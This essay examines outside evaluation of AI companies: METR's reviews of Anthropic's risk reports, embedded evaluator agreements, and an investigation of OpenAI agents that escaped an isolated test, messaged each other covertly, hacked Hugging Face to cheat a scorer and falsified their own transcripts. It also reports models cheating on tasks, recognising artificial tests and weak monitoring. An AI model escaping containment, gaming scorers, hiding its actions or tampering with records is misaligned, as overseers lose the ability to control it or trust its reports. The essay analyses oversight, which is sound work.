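This time there were five redactions. Anthropic justified four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR noted that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and thought Anthropic should also have cited its own operational security as a reason for the fifth. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm and the public would learn little, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage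 with little harm to itself.

METR again accepted the overall conclusion but had two main objections. The first was that Anthropic's search for bad behaviour might not be sensitive enough, partly because Opus 4.6 could probably tell that many of the test scenarios were artificial. Signs of minor misbehaviour had appeared outside Anthropic's assessment. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its software tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, although it had not checked both models in the same way. If Anthropic's assessment had missed such behaviour, it might also have missed something worse.

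The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could *not* do. The main evidence was a small staff survey, which METR doubted would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. METR also said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic privately told METR that one experiment, which tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. After hearing this, METR was slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to suspect that the other experiments had undetected faults.

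Anthropic sent its first version on 11 February and received METR's draft review on 25 February. It sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR finished a second review the next day. The revision resolved two significant objections and six minor ones. For example, METR had objected that the first version mainly addressed dangerous goals that might arise during reinforcement learning, when they could also arise at other stages of training.

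METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended the first, because it assessed the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. Readers of the pilot had learned only how many objections METR dropped, but these reviews showed what the objections were. Readers could therefore judge how strong Anthropic's argument had been before an outside reviewer helped improve it.

### The May 2026 review: a conclusion without adequate evidence

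METR's next review concerned the risk that AI systems could automate scientific research, which might bring dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, faster than anyone could prepare for them. Anthropic claimed in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic and so could not automate AI research, which it treated as an early indicator for every other field.

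Most of Anthropic's tests could no longer support the first step, because its models had reached the top of the scale. The company relied instead on the same survey of 16 employees that METR had criticised in March. For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations, an internal review and some results from its monitoring for faster progress. There were no redactions for METR to comment on, but the report relied on a good deal of unpublished evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included it. The four criteria for judging redactions did not apply to this evidence, because they cover only material that a company writes into a report and then removes.

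The survey's key question was whether, with modest improvements to the tools around it, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most reassuring answer employees could give was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Employees who put the chance at 1 per cent and at 45 per cent would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low.

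At first, three participants thought the model would probably reach the threshold, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five and afterwards reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question again, so METR counted the responses differently.

| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher within three months? | First answers | Anthropic's count after follow-up | METR's count after follow-up |
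|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| Likely | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

METR thought employees might find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, which gave no sign of strong pressure. Even without pressure, Anthropic could correct mistakes in only one direction, because it followed up only with the five people who gave worrying answers. Some of the eleven who chose "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the question.

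The wording may have encouraged reassuring answers too. Anthropic told participants that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached a higher level of risk, and put the key question under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had also found in its own experiments with software developers that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work.

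Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic had ruled out full automation and treated that as enough. AI could greatly accelerate research without automating all of it, for example by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while humans only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and after months of public use, no credible reports had emerged of the model doing so in any important field. METR (2026) stated that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

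METR's distinction is useful because a company can be right for reasons it has not shown. But some of the additional evidence that supported the conclusion existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. Anthropic could not have used that evidence, which was reassuring in May, to justify the release in February. If a model really were dangerous, releasing it and waiting to see whether anything went wrong would also be a poor way to find out.

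The exchange that led to the May review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave METR its unpublished evidence. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two final versions, one reviewing the report as it stood and the other assuming corrections that Anthropic was expected to make. The second version dropped the objection about the miscounted answer and a minor one about Anthropic omitting the word "modest" when describing improvements to the model's tools. Both versions kept the main objections. METR promised a further review if the public report differed significantly from the version it expected.

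### How far this resembles an adversarial process

These exchanges resemble written argument in court in some respects. Anthropic made a case, METR objected point by point, Anthropic answered or amended the case, and METR recorded their remaining disagreements. Each side knew what the other was going to publish. Anthropic had a fuller right of reply than most of the evaluated parties in the earlier cases, and used it to correct its own mistakes as well as METR's misunderstandings.

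Unlike a court, the review had no separate judge. METR investigated, argued and reached a verdict itself, and its verdict bound nobody. METR was also only partly an opponent. It described the pilot as criticism of Anthropic's case, rather than an independent assessment in which an evaluator builds its own case for or against safety. A full opponent would have looked for the strongest evidence that the model was dangerous, including on questions that Anthropic had not raised.

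In the May review, Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but METR supplied better evidence of its own and accepted the claim. The review would probably have ended differently if Anthropic had borne the burden of proof, as a plaintiff usually does in court. METR's approach was sensible for an evaluator trying to tell the public how large the risk was, because ignoring what it knew would have misled people. But it also meant that Anthropic faced few consequences for a weak report beyond some public criticism.

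There was no agreed standard for how much evidence a risk report needs. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued more broadly that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, since AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself.

Anthropic could also have vetoed the March and May reviews, but it did not. In March METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and in May Anthropic removed nothing. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wanted future agreements to let Anthropic redact reviews but not veto them.

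### What METR left out of its four-company report

METR had more editorial freedom in a separate project that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, and information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR assessed the risk itself instead of reviewing a company's argument. It asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop.

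METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments.

However, any company could leave without METR telling anyone, until it approved the use of its confidential information. A company could therefore have let METR assess it, seen an unfavourable private report and left. Readers know that four companies stayed, but they cannot tell whether a fifth dropped out. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, such a report will make the industry look safer than it is.

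METR also disclosed that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the work. It challenged redactions only when it considered them especially important, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes held back unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. A careful evaluator might drop such claims anyway, but METR listed this among the ways its relationships had affected its judgement. It stood by its conclusions and said that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

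Disclosing these pressures makes the report more credible, but readers still cannot tell how much difference they made. METR has no legal right to enter any of these companies, so a developer that dislikes one report can decline to take part in the next.

### Employee-like access

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR would become an embedded evaluator, an outsider working inside a company with access to its systems, records and staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explained that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator inside the company could see this material and report conclusions to the public. Anthropic added that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

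Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's position, because bank inspectors answer to a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there by invitation.

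Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted material. These terms followed a wider dispute between AI companies and evaluators over editorial control.

NDTV describes METR's position as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. For now, it would therefore need the company's permission to publish a finding that an Anthropic model could help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can make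 redactions, which they may challenge.

### The November reports

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. The larger one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which was broader than the redactions it had announced in October. METR had been working on the assessment for months, so the work may have begun under earlier terms.

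The blogger thezvi quotes METR's main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers. In May, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this possibility, as the company had considered only full automation.

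METR had access to much more than a written survey, including internal test scores, measures of training efficiency and computing use, and records of who had contributed to Anthropic's progress. It also interviewed about 15 key employees on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive subjects. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether.

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, but readers saw much less because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, say that they depended on redacted material and list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it as well. Ambiguous evidence like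 this would benefit most from more readers. In the COMPAS dispute, a third party found an error in ProPublica's dataset because the data were public, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check METR's interpretation in the same way.

The shorter report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), returned to the subject of the May review. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Cotra, again giving her own reading, went further, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

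Developers use thresholds to decide when they need stronger precautions, so this disagreement is more serious than a complaint about weak evidence. The terms reported in October cover what METR may see and publish, and under them Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed one of its own thresholds. thezvi accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but wanted Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested.

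## OpenAI and its outside investigators: the Hugging Face incident and what followed

Unlike METR's reviews of Anthropic, which concerned possible harm, the outside investigation at OpenAI began after harm had occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software when some of them escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. While OpenAI was still investigating, it invited three outside researchers to examine what the agents had done.

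### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, who was on contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, reported that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

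OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned, whether they cooperated and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six of these closely followed ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. A yes would partly excuse the company, but the question was fair because many of the agents that started cheating had been given impossible tasks by mistake.

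The agreement excluded most of the questions that bear on OpenAI's own responsibility. The investigators did not assess how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the breach extended or whether the company's planned repairs would work. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. In a conference talk, OpenAI had described agents using unauthorised message boards during training since May and compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The Decoder reports that METR had acknowledged that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

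OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. It gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which record everything an agent did and its written reasoning. On a second visit in early August, the investigators learned that OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could easily miss agents that had read the messages but behaved differently. When the investigators reported that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back for two more days and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen only because the agents had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

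The investigators could then check how complete the records were. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one, and estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. They say each return visit led them to revise and expand their report significantly. They had no right to insist on more than the original two days, and if OpenAI had kept to that limit, the public would have received a much weaker report.

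The outside investigators still could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but could not question the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They needed it because a single transcript often ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Nobody could read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

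The reading agents' mistakes were a serious weakness in the investigation. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and its account of one plainly deceptive act did not make the deception clear. The investigators noticed no lying but were not confident they would have caught it. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

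The figure of 1,200 agents depends less on the AI readers than some other findings do, because a plain text search returned a similar number of transcripts. The explanation of why the agents joined the attack is less certain, because it relies much more on excerpts and summaries that GPT-5.6 Sol selected. The attacking agents had also falsified small parts of at least 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators thought these changes were obvious, small-scale experiments but could not rule out subtler tampering.

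### Two reports on the same incident

OpenAI wrote its own report on the incident, drawing partly on the outside investigation. The investigators did not see that report before publication, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover checking the report's claims. Where the two reports match, they are therefore weaker evidence than two separate inquiries would be.

The outside report is most useful for separating what OpenAI told the investigators from what they checked. For example, it says that OpenAI provided the reason for starting the review period on 26 June and that confirming this reason was out of scope. It also estimates how much of the agents' activity was missing from the records. OpenAI's public account covered more of the incident's history, since its conference talk described events from May until after the attack.

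OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty of these quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it trained and used the main model. The investigators said that, apart from the redactions they marked, nothing important to their conclusions was missing.

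The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their conclusions but disclosed, as in METR's four-company report, that concern about relations with developers had affected their judgement. They worried that a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

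On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. About three weeks later, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three of its own safety researchers. Two of them say the company dismissed them over their contact with outside evaluators. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled confidential information. The company also cited another breach of trust.

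Both accounts may be partly true, because a conversation with an evaluator can also be a leak. To decide between them, an outsider would need to know what the researchers passed on, whether the evaluators already had permission to see it, and what the further breach was. The evidence on these points is not public.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling such conversations. Reuters has reported that AI companies fear evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, and an employee who decides alone which secrets to share could do damage. But evaluators need employees to speak freely, because outsiders need help interpreting company records. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI had to explain how it had selected the first transcripts before the investigators could judge how representative they were. Staff may also know about a failed test or a disabled monitor that an outsider would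 not think to ask about.

The dismissals could make staff more cautious even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who cannot tell which help to evaluators is permitted and which is misconduct have a strong reason to say nothing. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would reduce this problem, as would independent review of any punishment for breaking it. With both in place, the company could still punish someone for sending secrets to a competitor.

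### The November assessments

OpenAI had meanwhile begun to set terms for outside evaluators. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that on 22 September the company published four areas for them to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. Such a delay is customary for software security flaws but harder to justify for a finding that a model tends to deceive people, since users might want to know at once.

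In October, METR and Redwood Research published a summary of an earlier pilot review that had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a larger programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine the company's models and safeguards during training and internal use.

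| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, a test of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits; the second part is only provisionally agreed |
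| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; a public report, but no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings to be public |

OpenAI said the evaluators would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Evaluators can use checkpoints to see when an unwanted behavior first appeared, which is impossible with the finished model alone.

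Of the four outside investigators, Goodfire is the least like an outside judge, because its findings are mainly meant to help OpenAI improve its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report that Goodfire had turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for over $5 billion, which is some evidence that the company values its independence. Goodfire's work may still make the models safer, but a public verdict on OpenAI will have to come mainly from the other three.

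### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assessment is the most clearly structured. It concerns subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the training or controls that are supposed to keep it, or a later model, in line with its developer's intentions. Apollo will examine four claims:

1. OpenAI's training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
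3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Separate claims are easier to contest than a general statement that the models are "safe", because specific evidence could refute each one. A training task that rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes would refute the first claim, even if no one showed that the model had ever done harm. The third would fail if Apollo found a single clear attempt during internal use.

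The claims also depend on one another. If OpenAI reports no attempts at subversion because its monitors found none, that evidence is only as reliable as the monitors. If the fourth claim fails, it would therefore weaken the third. It would also weaken the second, because testers who cannot detect a model's plans may mistake its caution for good behaviour.

This design gives a better measure of adequate access than the phrase "employee-like". Apollo can test the first claim only if it sees what the training rewarded. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive relevant code, datasets and records of training runs, including rewards and the available reasoning, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints. That is a good basis for the test if the selected runs include the ones most likely to cause trouble. Testing the third claim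 requires records of ordinary internal use, because Apollo could not tell what OpenAI's monitors had missed if it saw only the behaviour they had flagged.

The drawback is that somebody has to choose the claims beforehand. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo limits access to particular claims, models and periods. The Hugging Face incident shows why this matters, since the agents' activity went beyond the period and systems the investigators could examine. An evaluator with broader access could follow an unexpected lead without negotiating a new agreement.

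### Approved people and attested statements

OpenAI has some control over the people involved in the evaluations, as well as the data. It chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. It must also approve the Transluce staff who work on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible because these people will handle valuable secrets, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI rejected someone for security reasons or for being a difficult critic.

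If an employee outside the approved group contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees therefore cannot report a problem confidentially through Apollo, and few are likely to approach it after the October dismissals.

Apollo can publish what approved employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information, confirming it as an official company statement, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

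Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo has the monitor's logs, it can check them and publish the finding without OpenAI's confirmation. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. OpenAI could refuse because the engineer was mistaken or because the engineer was right, and readers might learn only that it had declined to confirm something.

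The rule is useful because staff can be wrong, as Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure had shown, and because the company can later be held to a formal statement. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over claims that only its staff can support. It would be fairer to let Apollo publish an account clearly labelled as unconfirmed, alongside OpenAI's denial.

### What the evaluators can publish

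OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the agreement. Readers would then at least know that evidence is missing, though not what it showed.

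Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. The nonprofit will take no payment, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs. It can request more access during the work and will report what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information.

The most important restriction prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also internal, so under the same restriction the August investigators could not have published their findings about it. Internal models may be more capable than those on sale and may have fewer safeguards, so they are among the models the public most needs to know about.

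Transluce can take disputes with OpenAI over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Committee will also receive the unredacted findings. Many outside evaluators have no such form of appeal. Transluce describes the Committee as independent, but it is part of the organisation under evaluation and would be deciding what the public may learn about that organisation.

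### Measured against Altman's promise

OpenAI's programme does not provide the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted outside researchers to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Anthropic had given METR roughly that level of access.

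Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Reading them would help an evaluator find concerns that nobody had thought to put in a report. Slack also contains personal conversations and commercial secrets unrelated to safety, so OpenAI could reasonably limit access to certain channels, but it did not need to exclude Slack completely.

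Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argued that in a truly independent investigation OpenAI would not control so much of what investigators examine or give each of them different terms. Different terms can be justified, because someone studying a training run needs different records from someone reviewing tests, but they make it harder to notice when one investigator has received less than it needs.

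OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators could ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list, and that they had a process for getting official statements about what they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but it does not explain why Altman promised employee-like access two months earlier.

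OpenAI said the programme supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that it and five other technology companies had signed in September. Mowshowitz thought the programme plausibly met those commitments, but he noticed that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's stronger pledge and suspected that the company was retreating from it. He still welcomed the assessments, because nobody had forced OpenAI to allow them and it had chosen credible partners. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, though the details are not final. The terms of that assessment will be a good test of whether OpenAI is moving towards the pledge.

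### California goes to court

California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced the assessments. In a complaint filed in San Francisco Superior Court, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that it misled the public about safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed test environment for models it knew to be dangerous.

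Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the state has to weigh the potential harm against the social value of the conduct, and argues that the harm is greater.

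Bonta also called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's published finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Part of the case against OpenAI therefore relies on what the company itself disclosed, which may make other developers less willing to volunteer such information. The August investigators had the same worry.

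The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants each named defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, to pay $2,500 for each proven violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total might be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people who received a misleading statement. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably do more for safety than the penalties.

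OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) also records part of this response. Other developers' failures may show that the problem is difficult, but not that OpenAI took reasonable precautions. The August investigation cannot show this either, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed not to assess how effective the company's safeguards were.

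No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case proceeds, the state's lawyers can use discovery to demand relevant records from before 26 June and after 13 July. They could ask for the messages in which staff discussed known weaknesses in the test environment, and question managers under oath about why they went ahead. They could also call the three researchers OpenAI dismissed and employees it had not approved to speak to evaluators. A confidentiality agreement generally does not excuse a witness from answering a court's questions. If OpenAI withheld evidence without a valid reason, a judge could order it to hand the evidence over and penalise it if it refused, whereas Apollo or Transluce could only report the refusal.

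The state's lawyers can demand only material relevant to the case, OpenAI can withhold confidential advice from its own lawyers, and a judge may keep trade secrets from the public. The state would also need technical experts to interpret what it received, and a settlement could end the case before anyone testified. But the state could request the August investigators' private report, which includes full quotations from the agents' reasoning. It could also obtain Transluce's unredacted findings if the judge considered them relevant. Those findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, one of the two named defendants.

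## Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

Every outside evaluator working inside Anthropic or OpenAI is there by invitation, and the company also pays some of them. The best evidence on how such ties affect findings comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Auditors who depended on factories for business routinely reported false readings. Most of the false readings disappeared when the researchers changed who chose the auditors and how they were paid.

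### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A scheme begun in 1996 required Gujarat's heavily polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year to measure pollution in the plant's air and wastewater. To prevent cheating, audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and auditors could lose their licence for a false report. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that an honest one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

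The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, the researchers left about half of them under the usual arrangement and changed four things for the rest. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

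Towards the end, the engineers re-measured pollution at plants in both groups so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the actual levels. In the table, "just under the limit" means 75 to 100 per cent of the limit.

| Readings late in the experiment | Usual arrangement | Reformed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
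| Soot and dust just under the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Auditors seem to have favoured readings just under the limit because these looked plausible and attracted no attention. The reform greatly reduced this practice but did not end it.

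Firms that worked under both arrangements were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when auditing a plant in the reformed group, so the difference was not due to that group having more honest firms.

The factories in that group then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in wastewater. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants also had the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power less than 10 per cent of the time when its own inspectors found the plant slightly over a limit, but over 70 per cent of the time when they found it at more than ten times the limit.

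### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure what each one contributed. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay contributed. The researchers had not randomised that change separately, so this is weaker evidence than the main result. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-measurement, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

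Someone other than the developer could assign and pay AI evaluators fairly easily, but repeating their measurements would be harder. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later with the same instrument, but no instrument can check a claim that a model poses a very low risk of sabotage. An overseer could instead rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests, or hand over a model with a planted flaw, as in the auditing games, and pay evaluators according to how well they did. The overseer should include sound models and reward accuracy, because paying for every reported fault would encourage false alarms.

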